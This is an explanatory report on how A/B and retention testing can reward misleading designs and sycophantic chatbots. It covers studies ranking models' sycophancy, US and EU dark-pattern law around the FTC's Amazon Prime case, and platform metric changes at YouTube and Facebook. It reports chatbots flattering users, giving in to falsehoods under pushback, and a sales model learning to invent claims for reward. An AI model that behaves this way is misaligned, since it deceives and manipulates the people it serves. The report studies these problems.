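Sycophancy is still common enough to measure easily, and it varies widely between models. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models on personal and workplace conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 were in the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the worst. Many models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than workplace ones. Companies have since released newer models, so this ranking may be out of date.

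Sycophancy can depend as much on the subject of a conversation as on the model. Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined conversations where people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A model could therefore have a good average score but do badly on subjects where people have few ways to check its answers.

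TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, but repeated it after several rounds of pushback. One of the universities says that AI companies have made substantial changes since that study. Users still disagree about how much ChatGPT flatters them. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some found the flattery as bad as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested it had improved, though five tests by one person are weak evidence either way.

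A model could pass a sycophancy benchmark through the API, the connection that programmers use, and still be more flattering in the company's app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares models' answers in their chat interfaces with their answers through the API. One of its tests describes the same conflict from each person's point of view, to see whether the model sides with whoever is asking.

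### Retention tests as a form of evolution

A/B tests might make chatbots more sycophantic even if no company trained them on thumbs-up ratings. A change to a model or its system prompt can affect almost every answer, including ones its designers never considered. Suppose a company tries each update on some of its users and adopts it only if more of them keep coming back. This works like natural selection, with updates as the mutations, and small effects can accumulate because each version builds on the last. It also resembles reinforcement learning where an update gets a reward of 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails.

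An update can improve retention by making the chatbot more useful, but it might be easier to make the chatbot agree more often, end its answers with another question, hide its uncertainty or encourage emotional attachment. If GG passed a retention test partly because it flattered people, OpenAI judged the next candidate against a model that already flattered them. Going back one version, as OpenAI did in April, would then undo only the latest increase in flattery.

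This argument is more about what could happen than what has happened. A decision to accept or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, whereas OpenAI could collect millions of preferences a day from ChatGPT users for training. A/B tests have therefore probably done little to shape chatbots so far. Their influence would grow if companies constantly tested small changes to models and prompts. OpenAI bought the testing company Statsig in September 2025.

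Return visits are also a doubtful measure of whether a chatbot is good for people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more. But these users would rank highest on a measure of retention, despite their poor outcomes.

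A company could check for this kind of selection by testing successive versions of its chatbot for behaviour that keeps people talking without helping them. For example, it could count how often the chatbot asks a follow-up question after fully answering, or recommends a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free. If these counts rose from version to version although nobody had asked for such behaviour, the tests used to approve each version would be a likely cause.

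## Whether the law requires proof of intent

Under most US and EU laws on misleading designs, regulators have to show that a design misled people or was likely to, but not that anyone meant it to. What the company or its executives knew matters mainly for fines and personal liability. The EU's AI Act is a partial exception, because it bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

An invented example helps compare these laws. An online marketplace lets a bandit algorithm choose among four labels for a checkout button, and the algorithm settles on "Continue with free delivery". Pressing the button also starts a membership that costs $10 a month after a free trial, and gives the marketplace permission to sell the customer's data. Both terms appear only in small print. The copywriter just wanted a short label. The algorithm's log shows that many new members ask for a refund as soon as they are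 charged, but nobody reads the log.

### Deception and knowledge in US law

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead, so good faith is no defence against an order to stop.

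Getting money from the company is harder, because the FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5 alone. It can seek a penalty for breaking a more specific consumer protection rule, but only if the company had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. The FTC can seek refunds for breaking such a rule without proving knowledge. If the company broke no such rule, the FTC can get refunds only by showing that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.

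For online subscriptions, the more specific law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. It covers any online sale in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, as with automatic renewal. In the FTC's case against Amazon, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) sets out the law's three requirements, none of which mentions intent. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining billing information, get the customer's "express informed consent" before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

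### Amazon's tests of clearer screens

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming video. Many shoppers without it saw an offer page on their way to the checkout. A large orange button with words such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" signed them up, and a much less noticeable link let them decline. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023), Amazon's staff repeatedly proposed "clarity" improvements, their term for changes that would reduce accidental sign-ups.

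| Year | What staff proposed or tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A test with "Start your 30-day FREE trial" on the button, a plain "No Thanks" link and a more visible price | Subscriptions fell, and the Prime team ended the project |
| 2019 | A memo told executives that "customers sign up without knowing they did" | Senior vice president Russell Grandinetti allowed only changes that would not hurt sign-ups |
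| 2020 | Amazon gave US shoppers a "No thanks" button, a visible price and a clearer sign-up button | Subscriptions fell, and executives reversed the changes in December |
| 2021 | Staff again asked for clearer screens | A memo warned of a "shock to business performance", and Amazon made changes only after the FTC began investigating in March |

These are the FTC's allegations, and the public version of the complaint omits the size of the falls. Amazon disputed the FTC's interpretation. Several employees testified that few customers had joined unintentionally, and the three executives whom the FTC also sued said they did not believe the screens were deceptive.

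Fewer sign-ups on a clearer screen do not prove that the old one tricked people, because some shoppers may have understood the old offer and overlooked the new, less prominent one. But Amazon also had surveys in which people who cancelled said they had never meant to join, and in September 2020 it estimated how many subscribers did not know they had Prime.

One internal memo identified a flaw in the tests. They compared sign-ups and paying members on each new screen with those on the existing screens, where the totals included people who had joined by accident. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 shoppers join on the old screen, 15 of them by accident. A new screen prevents every accident and persuades 5 more people to join knowingly. The test shows a 20% fall in sign-ups, from 50 to 40, even though the number of people who chose Prime rose from 35 to 40.

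The way Amazon judged its teams made this worse. It assessed the Prime team largely on subscriber numbers, and a separate design team partly on how many customer frustrations it removed. At a September 2018 meeting, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones.

If the FTC's account is right, executives knew from at least 2018 that the more profitable screen signed up some people by accident, and they kept it. The record is less clear about how the screen began. In a draft from late 2020, designers and researchers who knew the product described the company's techniques as "designed to mislead or trick users", but that does not establish what the person who first wrote the button intended.

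### The September 2025 rulings

On September 17, 2025, five days before trial, the court decided the parts of the case it considered too clear to need a jury. It ruled that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had broken the first requirement by collecting billing information before it disclosed Prime's terms. Shoppers chose a payment method on one page and saw the terms on the next. Amazon argued that it asked for consent to use the billing information when it showed the terms, but the law requires disclosure before the seller obtains that information.

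This ruling did not depend on intent, or even on whether the page order had misled anyone. A shop could break the same requirement by putting its pages in the wrong order with no intent to deceive.

The court left the jury the more difficult questions of whether the disclosures were clear and conspicuous, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. All three depended on how a reasonable consumer would understand the screens. The FTC had a survey suggesting that people joined without informed consent, while Amazon had studies and expert testimony suggesting that shoppers were familiar with such designs. The court found that a reasonable jury could agree with either side.

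The three executives' personal liability depended partly on what they knew. To hold an executive personally liable, the FTC must show that the executive took part in the unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. The FTC must also show that the executive knew about the misrepresentation, was recklessly indifferent to its truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. But it does not have to prove that the executive intended to defraud anyone.

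The US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, who had run Prime, would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon. Both had received reports about accidental sign-ups, and their later testimony that they had not meant to break the law did not create a genuine factual dispute for a jury to decide. Grandinetti's involvement was less certain, so the court left his liability to the jury.

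### The $2.5 billion settlement

The trial began on September 22, and the parties settled on the fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing, but they must comply with the order for three years. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *Amazon will pay $2.5 billion to Prime subscribers* (2025).

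The FTC estimated that 35 million people had joined unintentionally or been deterred from cancelling. The refund fund averages about $43 for each of them, or roughly three months of Prime at $14.99. The whole settlement is about a tenth of annual Prime fees, which were $25 billion according to the complaint. The public documents do not show how much of that came from people who had joined by accident, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the screens were profitable even after the settlement.

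Amazon must now show a clear button for declining Prime, and the button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon must also clearly disclose the price and renewal terms, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join.

The FTC had obtained a civil penalty in only two earlier ROSCA cases. This one settled before a verdict, so it did not establish how much knowledge a court would infer from a company's A/B tests.

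### California's rule on effect

California's privacy law gives people rights such as refusing the sale of their personal data, and consent that a company gets through a dark pattern does not count. Under section 7004(c) of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, in force since January 1, 2026, a screen is a dark pattern if it "has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The company's intent is "not determinative", but it is a factor to consider.

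If a company did not intend the effect but knows about it and does not fix it, the screen "is still a dark pattern". The examples in the regulations include a "yes" button that is larger or more eye-catching than the "no" button, and a page that suddenly reverses the usual order of "yes" and "no". Dickinson used the same reversal to show how a test can count mistakes as sign-ups.

An earlier draft would have applied regardless of intent, and Consumer Reports (2022), a consumer group, strongly objected when the agency made intent a factor. Under the version that followed, reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, a screen that a company knew about and did not fix "may still be" a dark pattern. A company's "deliberate ignorance" of a screen's effect could also count against it.

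The current version is stricter about known problems but omits that last sentence, on deliberate ignorance. In a draft explanation of the changes, the CPPA (2024) called the sentence unnecessary. This makes sense if effect alone is enough, because a company then gains little by not looking for problems. The agency's enforcement staff took that view of the law in *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (CPPA, 2024), writing that dark patterns are "about effect, not intent". The deletion could still matter in a borderline case if a company claimed innocent intentions, because the agency could no longer cite a sentence specifically about deliberate ignorance.

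In May 2025 the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because its website's tool for refusing data sales had not worked for 40 days. The retailer had relied on outside software, and the agency found that it would have noticed the fault if it had monitored its website. The tool was broken rather than misleading, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that doesn't read its logs.

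Section 7004 covers only privacy requests and consent to the use of personal data, so it has no bearing on whether a headline or an ordinary subscription offer is misleading.

### Consumer law and platform law in the EU

The EU's main consumer law on misleading practices, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, also defines them by their effect. A practice is misleading if it contains false information or "deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer", and is likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Even a literally true statement can meet this test. Courts and authorities can order a company to stop a misleading practice "even without proof of actual loss or damage or of intention or negligence".

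In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to an honest mistake. An Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts, but then also gave rooms to a competitor. The court ruled that the brochure could be a misleading practice even if the agency had taken all reasonable care. A company whose bandit algorithm picked a misleading button label would have a weaker excuse, because it could have checked the label itself.

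Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service". The law's introduction describes dark patterns as practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". However, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the consumer directive or the EU's data protection law already covers, so it excludes many of the subscription and consent screens that people usually call dark patterns.

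The European Commission can fine a very large platform under the Digital Services Act only if the platform broke the law "intentionally or negligently". Negligence is much easier to prove than intent, and a platform's failure to read the results of its own tests might qualify as negligence.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision of this kind. One of the three violations was the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, which users could buy without X meaningfully verifying who they were. X had openly chosen to sell the mark, so the case did not test how the law treats a design that an algorithm selected.

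The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to fill gaps in consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design and personalization. A public consultation ended in October 2025, and the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the existing laws will still apply for some time.

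### "Purposefully" manipulative AI

The AI Act's ban on manipulation is harder to interpret. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting ..." of people. The techniques must also cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

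The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, while "or the effect" seems to make it unnecessary. One way to reconcile them is to require that the technique be intended, but not its result. A company that deliberately built a manipulative chatbot would then be liable for distortions it had not planned, but the ban would not cover a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it to.

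The Commission rejected such a narrow reading in its guidelines of February 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft guidelines do not require human intent to deceive, because it is enough that the system uses the techniques. Another firm, Freshfields, reports that manipulative techniques include those that "objectively aim" to influence or control behaviour, and that deceptive techniques include presenting false information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. The ban could therefore cover a sales model that learned to invent claims because customers rewarded them, as the prosecutor did in Wei and colleagues' mock trials.

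According to Freshfields, however, the guidelines may exclude manipulation that is merely incidental, under certain conditions. A developer could argue that occasional false claims were an accidental result of training the model to make sales. That argument would be weaker if the developer had measured the false claims and released the model anyway, or if training had made them much more common.

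The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). A court could therefore give more weight to the word "purposefully" than the Commission does.

### The unread log under each test

The table shows how these rules apply to the marketplace's button. The second column is for the case where nobody has read the log. The third is for the case where an analyst has reported the refund requests but managers have kept the button.

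| Rule | Nobody has read the log | Managers know and keep the button |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, order to stop | Likely violation if reasonable customers would miss the small print | The same |
| ROSCA, refunds | Likely violation, because customers did not give informed consent | The same |
| ROSCA, civil penalty | The FTC must argue that the refund requests imply knowledge | Much easier to prove |
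| Executive's personal liability in the US | Only if the executive was recklessly indifferent or avoided finding out | Likely for an executive who saw the report and could change the button |
| California, consent to data sales | Consent is void if the effect is substantial | The same, with less room for argument |
| EU consumer directive | Misleading if the average consumer is likely to be deceived | The same, probably with a larger fine |
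| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably does not apply, because other EU laws cover the membership and the data | The same |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably no violation, because a $10 charge is unlikely to be significant harm | Purpose is easier to argue, but the harm is still small |

A bandit that only counts clicks on four fixed labels may also be too simple to fall under the AI Act, which covers software that infers how to produce its outputs. The Act would be much more likely to apply if a language model wrote the labels and learned from the sign-ups, though the harm would still have to be significant.

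In nearly every row, reading the log makes little difference to whether the marketplace has to change the button, but it greatly affects the size of the penalty and who has to pay it.

### Test records as evidence

A/B tests leave unusually good evidence. A company that tested a clear screen against a confusing one has a record of how much it gained from the confusion, and emails about the result show who knew about it. Lindsay and Ghani's liability rested largely on reports that colleagues had sent them.

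Companies may respond by writing less down. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that Amazon staff marked documents about accidental sign-ups as "privileged", a label for confidential legal advice, even though they contained no such advice. After a program manager raised a problem in an email to many colleagues, a vice president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". In the first year of the FTC's investigation, Amazon handed over fewer than 9,000 documents. The FTC realized it was missing important documents only when Business Insider published leaked material.

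A company can also avoid creating evidence that it knew a design was misleading. Suppose a misleading button earns $5 million, and regulators have a 10% chance of catching it. If they catch it, the company must refund the $5 million and, if it knew the button was misleading, pay another $60 million.

| What the company does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Never checks, keeps the button | $5 million − 10% of $5 million = $4.5 million gain |
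| Checks, keeps the button | $5 million − 10% of $65 million = $1.5 million loss |
| Checks, removes the button | No gain or loss |

The penalty deters a company that knows the button is misleading, because removing it costs less than keeping it. But a company that never checks ends up with the most money. To remove that advantage, being caught would have to cost a company at least $50 million in total, whether or not it knew. Refunds alone cannot do this unless regulators catch every case.

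Companies have other reasons to check whether their content misleads people. Misled customers may leave, and a company that finds a problem early can fix it before it owes more refunds. Records of these checks can also help a company defend itself in court. Amazon relied on studies of what shoppers understood to argue that its screens were clear, and a company that had tested comprehension before launch would have better evidence than one that hired experts after being sued.

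The law also limits ignorance as a defense. In the US, an executive who suspects fraud and avoids learning more can be personally liable. California used to advise companies to test whether their privacy screens work and don't undermine people's choices, and now requires them to. But the California rule, section 7004, does not specify how to test or how many people may misunderstand a screen before it fails, so a company could settle for a very weak test.

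### Whether intent should matter

The best argument for judging by effect is that, if regulators had to prove intent, a company could escape the law by letting a bandit algorithm choose its content and truthfully reporting that nobody meant to deceive. Its customers would lose the same amount of money as if someone had. Intent is also hard to prove even where it exists, which was one of Consumer Reports' objections to making it a factor in California.

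Defenders of an intent requirement reasonably worry about honest mistakes. The law firm Cozen O'Connor points out in *California Announces Dark Patterns as an Enforcement Priority* that dark patterns often arise unintentionally, for example when a company adds a newly required privacy choice to an old screen and people don't notice it. Even a good screen will confuse some people. If 2% of a million customers misread it, a regulator could make the company look reckless by quoting only the number who acted under a false belief, which is 20,000.

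Rules based on effect could also cover ordinary persuasion, since every successful advertisement changes what people do. Amazon argued that the FTC's reading of ROSCA would prohibit truthful commercial speech, and that the law was too vague because a company could only guess what counted as a "simple" way to cancel. The court rejected the vagueness argument, partly because Amazon had earlier called ROSCA a clear statute, and refused to rule for Amazon on the free speech argument before trial.

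Requiring proof of intent would be a poor way to protect legitimate persuasion. Advertisers nearly always intend to influence people, so an intent to influence does not separate honest ads from deceptive ones. An intent to deceive would, but companies seldom record it. Existing laws mostly protect persuasion through standards based on what a reasonable or average consumer would believe and whether the effect was substantial. Those standards are vague in borderline cases, but they concern what people understood, which researchers can measure.

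US law separates stopping a misleading practice from punishing it, which answers much of the concern about honest mistakes. A company that misled people by accident has to change the screen and may have to return money it should not have received, but the heaviest penalties are for companies that knew they were misleading people. This is fair to a small shop that copied a misleading button, but too lenient on a company that runs thousands of tests a year and never checks what its customers understood.

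Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring companies above a certain size to test whether users understand a sample of their winning variants. They could also waive penalties when a company finds a problem itself, fixes it and refunds the affected customers, so that checking would reduce a company's legal risk. The waiver would have to exclude companies that found a problem and delayed fixing it, or it would protect the conduct that the FTC alleged at Amazon.

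## How organizations noticed and what they changed

Some companies looked for the harm their tests had missed, while others learned of it from angry users or a newspaper. Most then changed what they measured, how long they measured it, or what their software was allowed to promote.

### How problems came to light

The strongest evidence came from holdout groups, randomly chosen users whom a company excludes from its changes for months or years. Platforms such as Facebook use them to measure the combined effect of many experiments, as Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

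Facebook learned the long-term effect of several quality filters by switching them off for a random group of users, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The filters against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show ads) mattered most. After a month without the filters, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A team that stopped the test after a month would have concluded that the filters were bad for business.

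Other problems surfaced because people complained. YouTube heard around 2011 that its home feeds were full of "sensational or off-putting videos", according to Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*. Employees at OpenAI and Amazon raised concerns before the public did. Reporters and regulators exposed Meta's scam ads and Amazon's sign-up screens.

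The original tests could have provided some of these warnings. A holdout is much the same experiment run for longer, and almost any test can include a survey. A few hundred readers could have told a publisher whether an article matched its headline. But better tests would not have replaced reporters and regulators, because Meta and Amazon already had internal evidence of harm when outsiders exposed it.

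### Counting attention instead of clicks

In February 2014 Upworthy, then famous for its curiosity headlines, announced that it would judge itself mainly by "attention minutes", Nieman Lab reported. According to Columbia Journalism Review, its software estimated how long people spent reading or watching from signs such as whether a video was paused, how the mouse moved, and whether the tab was open. The World Economic Forum's *It's not what you read, it's how long you read it for* (2014) quotes an interview in which Upworthy's marketing chief called the measure "a core company goal".

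It is unclear how much this changed the headlines, because Upworthy's test archive has no reading times for individual articles. Upworthy also had a commercial reason to make the announcement. Digiday pointed out that most of Upworthy's traffic came from Facebook, which was talking about promoting "quality" content.

Some headline-testing tools now record what happens after the click. Chartbeat, which sells one to publishers, counts a "quality click" when a reader actively spends at least 15 seconds on the article. In an example on its help page, 39,084 visitors saw the winning headline, about 438 clicked, and about 363 of those stayed that long. It is unclear from the page whether the software chooses winners by all clicks or only by quality clicks. Parse.ly's rival tool counts a visitor's first click as a success, according to the company's *Headline testing process*.

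Chartbeat's own figures suggest that winning headlines do not usually drive readers away at once. *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* covers tests from January to June 2025. Winning headlines written with AI raised the click-through rate by 55% on average and clicks followed by reading by 68%. Winners in tests without AI raised them by 50% and 54%. If winners had mostly attracted people who left disappointed, clicks followed by reading should have risen less than clicks. However, as at Baidu, some readers may have stayed only to look for what the headline had promised.

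### YouTube's changes of metric

YouTube has changed its main measure of success twice. At first its recommendations favoured videos that got clicks. In its account of the system, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like footage of a Wimbledon match but finds somebody in a bedroom talking about it. In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a measure, and views immediately fell by 20%.

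When YouTube announced the change, it said total viewing time had risen immediately, but some creators were already trying to exploit the new measure. Some made their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube said neither would necessarily work, because it was trying to lengthen the whole visit, including the videos people watched next.

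YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, software trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have rated each video.

An invented example shows how each measure stops one trick and rewards another. Suppose YouTube shows each of four videos about back pain to 1,000 people:

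| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Share of minutes rated 4–5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 40 | 5 | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Title promises an instant cure, video has none | 80 | 1 | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Speaker keeps promising a secret exercise and never shows it | 60 | 6 | 360 | 30% | 108 |
| False cure that viewers believe | 50 | 5 | 250 | 90% | 225 |

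The video with the false title ranks first by clicks, the one with the endless promise by watch time, and the one with the false cure by valued watch time. The accurate video never ranks first, although it places above the one with the empty title once YouTube ranks by watch time.

YouTube's staff know about these weaknesses. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that viewers may keep watching a video while waiting for a payoff that never comes, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. He added that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". YouTube also acknowledges that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat.

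For news and information, YouTube also uses human evaluators. They assess, among other things, whether a video delivers on its promise and whether it is inaccurate or deceptive, and software learns to imitate their ratings. YouTube says it began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, and that this cut by 70% the US watch time that came from recommending them to non-subscribers. The figure covers only videos that the system recognized as borderline.

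Misleading titles and thumbnails were still a problem after YouTube had counted watch time for twelve years. In December 2024, YouTube (2024) announced stronger enforcement against titles and thumbnails that promise what the video does not deliver, starting in India. One of its examples was a video titled "the president resigned!" that did not address any resignation.

### Longer tests

Google developed a way to measure what people learn over months of seeing ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines "ads blindness", the habit of ignoring ads after seeing too many bad ones. Running a test for longer was not enough, because the slow change in habits was small and seasonal shifts or other updates to the search engine could easily hide it.

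To find out whether a test had changed users' behaviour, organizations showed both groups the same page after it ended. Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months and the other does not, and then both see the ordinary page. If the first group still clicks less, the extra ads must have changed its behaviour.

A second method gave results while the test was still running. Each day, the researchers showed the extra ads to a new random sample of people who normally saw the ordinary page, and compared this sample with the people who had been seeing extra ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, so only their past experience differed.

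In both methods, the researchers identified people by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. They found that the change in people's willingness to click roughly followed a curve that is steep at first and then levels off:

change after t weeks = final change × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The constant τ sets how quickly people learn. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 4% immediately but eventually cost 6% as people learn not to click, with τ equal to six weeks. After two weeks the loss from learning is only 1.7%, so the test shows a gain of 2.3%. The gain becomes a loss in the seventh week, and after twelve weeks revenue is 1.2% lower than without the extra ads.

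*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports that people's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, and of the pages those ads led to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for long-term effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

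Because each study took about three months, the team built a model that predicted the long-term effect from short-term measures of ad quality. The model did not cover changes to page design, which the researchers found much harder to understand, so it could not have predicted the long-term effect of a less noticeable ad label. And people can learn to avoid bad ads only if they realize that the ads were bad.

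Facebook ran an even longer experiment, on notifications. The blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists, who sent some users only a few notifications that they were likely to rate highly. Those users visited less at first, but their visits slowly recovered, and after a year they used Facebook more than people who got the usual number of notifications.

Notification click counts misled a team at Instagram in a different way. Meta (2022) found that when software chose notifications by predicted click-through rate, it sent many to active users who would probably have seen the same posts anyway. A high click-through rate therefore partly reflected who was already about to open the app.

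### How often a short test gets the answer wrong

Most short tests seem to show correctly whether a long-term effect is positive or negative. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative over time. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

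But the experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. Facebook's clickbait result reversed between one month and two years. A comparison of two-week and two-month results could miss a reversal that slow, so the reassuring Netflix figure is weak evidence about clickbait.

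Running every test for longer is hardly practical. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year, so about 960 would be running at any moment if each lasted two weeks, and more than 25,000 if each lasted a year. Companies therefore run a few long experiments to learn which short-term measures predict the results they care about. They can also find a measure by reasoning about how satisfied users behave, as Bing did with sessions per user.

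Teams can exploit those measures too. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. If a team sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60.

Evidence from ordinary usage data also needs careful interpretation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring a subject in depth predicted whether people kept returning better than shallow browsing did. But people who save many items may return more because they have more free time. At the music service Pandora, estimates from ordinary usage data sometimes had the opposite sign from the result of a 21-month experiment.

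### Facebook's penalties for clickbait

Facebook encouraged clickbait headlines before it tried to suppress them. In December 2013 it began to reward article links that got many clicks, according to MarTech's *How Facebook is stepping up its whack-a-mole war against clickbait now*. By summer 2014, a Facebook survey had found that people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article 80% of the time. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) announced the first penalty for clickbait that August.

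The last column of this table gives plausible ways around each version, not documented ones.

| Year | What Facebook looked for | How a publisher might avoid the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | People who clicked and came straight back, and links with many clicks but few likes or comments | Put the promised detail at the end of the article, or ask readers for likes |
| 2016 | Phrases common in clickbait, and the sites and pages that often posted it | Invent new phrases or start a new site |
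| 2017 | Exaggerating and withholding headlines separately, and individual posts as well as whole sites | State something false in plain words |

Facebook had to define a misleading headline for the 2016 version, which it had not needed to do in 2014 because that version used readers' behaviour. Staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether each one withheld information needed to understand the story and whether it exaggerated enough to create "misleading expectations", according to eWeek's *Facebook Updates Algorithm to Combat Clickbait in News Feeds*. Software then learned which phrases were common in the clickbait group, much as a spam filter does.

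Two years after first penalizing clickbait, Facebook conceded that pages still relied on it, according to a quote in IBTimes UK's *Facebook continues crackdown on clickbait by tweaking its News Feed formula*. The 2017 update treated exaggerating and withholding information as separate signals, Gonzales wrote in *Facebook's anti-clickbait measures looking to be more precise*. Facebook's example of exaggeration was the headline "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" on an article about eating too many. The company also planned to extend its tests beyond English, Nieman Lab reported.

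A filter based on phrases can catch "you won't believe what happens next", but it would miss a plainly worded headline reporting a resignation that never happened. It can also penalize a teasing headline that deceives nobody. To catch false headlines, a platform would have to compare each one with its article, as Baidu's checking model does during training.

The two-year experiment is good evidence that such filters eventually made users more active. But it switched off several filters together, so it does not isolate the effect of the clickbait penalty.

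### What happened to Upworthy

Upworthy got most of its readers from Facebook, so it is an obvious publisher to check for the effect of the penalties. Bercovici reported that it had more than 10 million unique visitors in June 2014, two months before the first penalty. Even a steep fall after the penalty would not show that the penalty caused it, because Upworthy had changed its goals in February, its click-through rates were falling over the period of its archive, and readers may have been tiring of a style that many rivals had copied.

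The claim that Facebook's clickbait penalties caused Upworthy to lose readers is plausible but unproven. Facebook predicted in 2014 that only "a small set of publishers" would lose distribution, and it did not name them. Facebook could test the claim with its own records by comparing posts that its software only just classified as clickbait with posts that just missed that classification. The two groups would be almost identical except for the penalty, so a sudden drop in readers at the cutoff would be strong evidence of the penalty's effect.

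### Checks before a launch

A company can also try to stop a misleading variant that wins an A/B test before it reaches all users. Guardrail metrics can do this if they get worse when people are misled, but general satisfaction is usually not sensitive enough. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most ranking changes move satisfaction surveys too little for a company to detect. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy" for everyday product decisions.

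Suppose a new button misleads 2% of users, and half of them answer "dissatisfied" instead of "satisfied" on a survey, lowering satisfaction from 60% to 59%. A company would need about 38,000 survey answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If it instead asked people what they had just agreed to, wrong answers might rise from 5% to 7%, and about 2,200 answers per version would be enough. The company could also identify users who were misled but still satisfied.

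Narrower surveys have had some success. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely people were to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But answers depend heavily on wording, so a company that wants a variant to pass could keep rewording the question until it does.

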